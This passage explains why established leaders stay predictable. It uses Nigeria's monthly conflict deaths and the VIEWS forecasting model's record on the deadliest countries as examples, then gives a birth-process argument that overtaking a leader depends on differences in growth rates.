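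Established leaders can also stay predictable for a long time, as highly cited papers often do. Nigeria recorded more than 100 deaths from conflicts involving the government in almost every month from mid-2013 to 2021. Only one month in that period, March 2018, with 19 deaths, fell below the VIEWS threshold of 25. A forecast made three years ahead that Nigeria would exceed the threshold in a given month would almost always have been right.

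According to ReliefWeb, VIEWS also correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Repeating the previous year's list might have done about as well, so these results are better evidence that the deadliest countries stay much the same from year to year than that the model has skill.

Feedback can protect a leader. In the simple birth process described earlier, chance gives the final size of a population of 1,000 a relative error of about 3%, and that of a rival population of 500 an error of about 4.5%. If both grow at the same rate, the rival is practically certain not to catch up through luck. If the rival's growth rate is higher by 0.05 a year, however, it catches up after about 14 years. Forecasting when a leader will lose its place therefore requires knowing the difference in growth rates, which can't be worked out from the current ranking.
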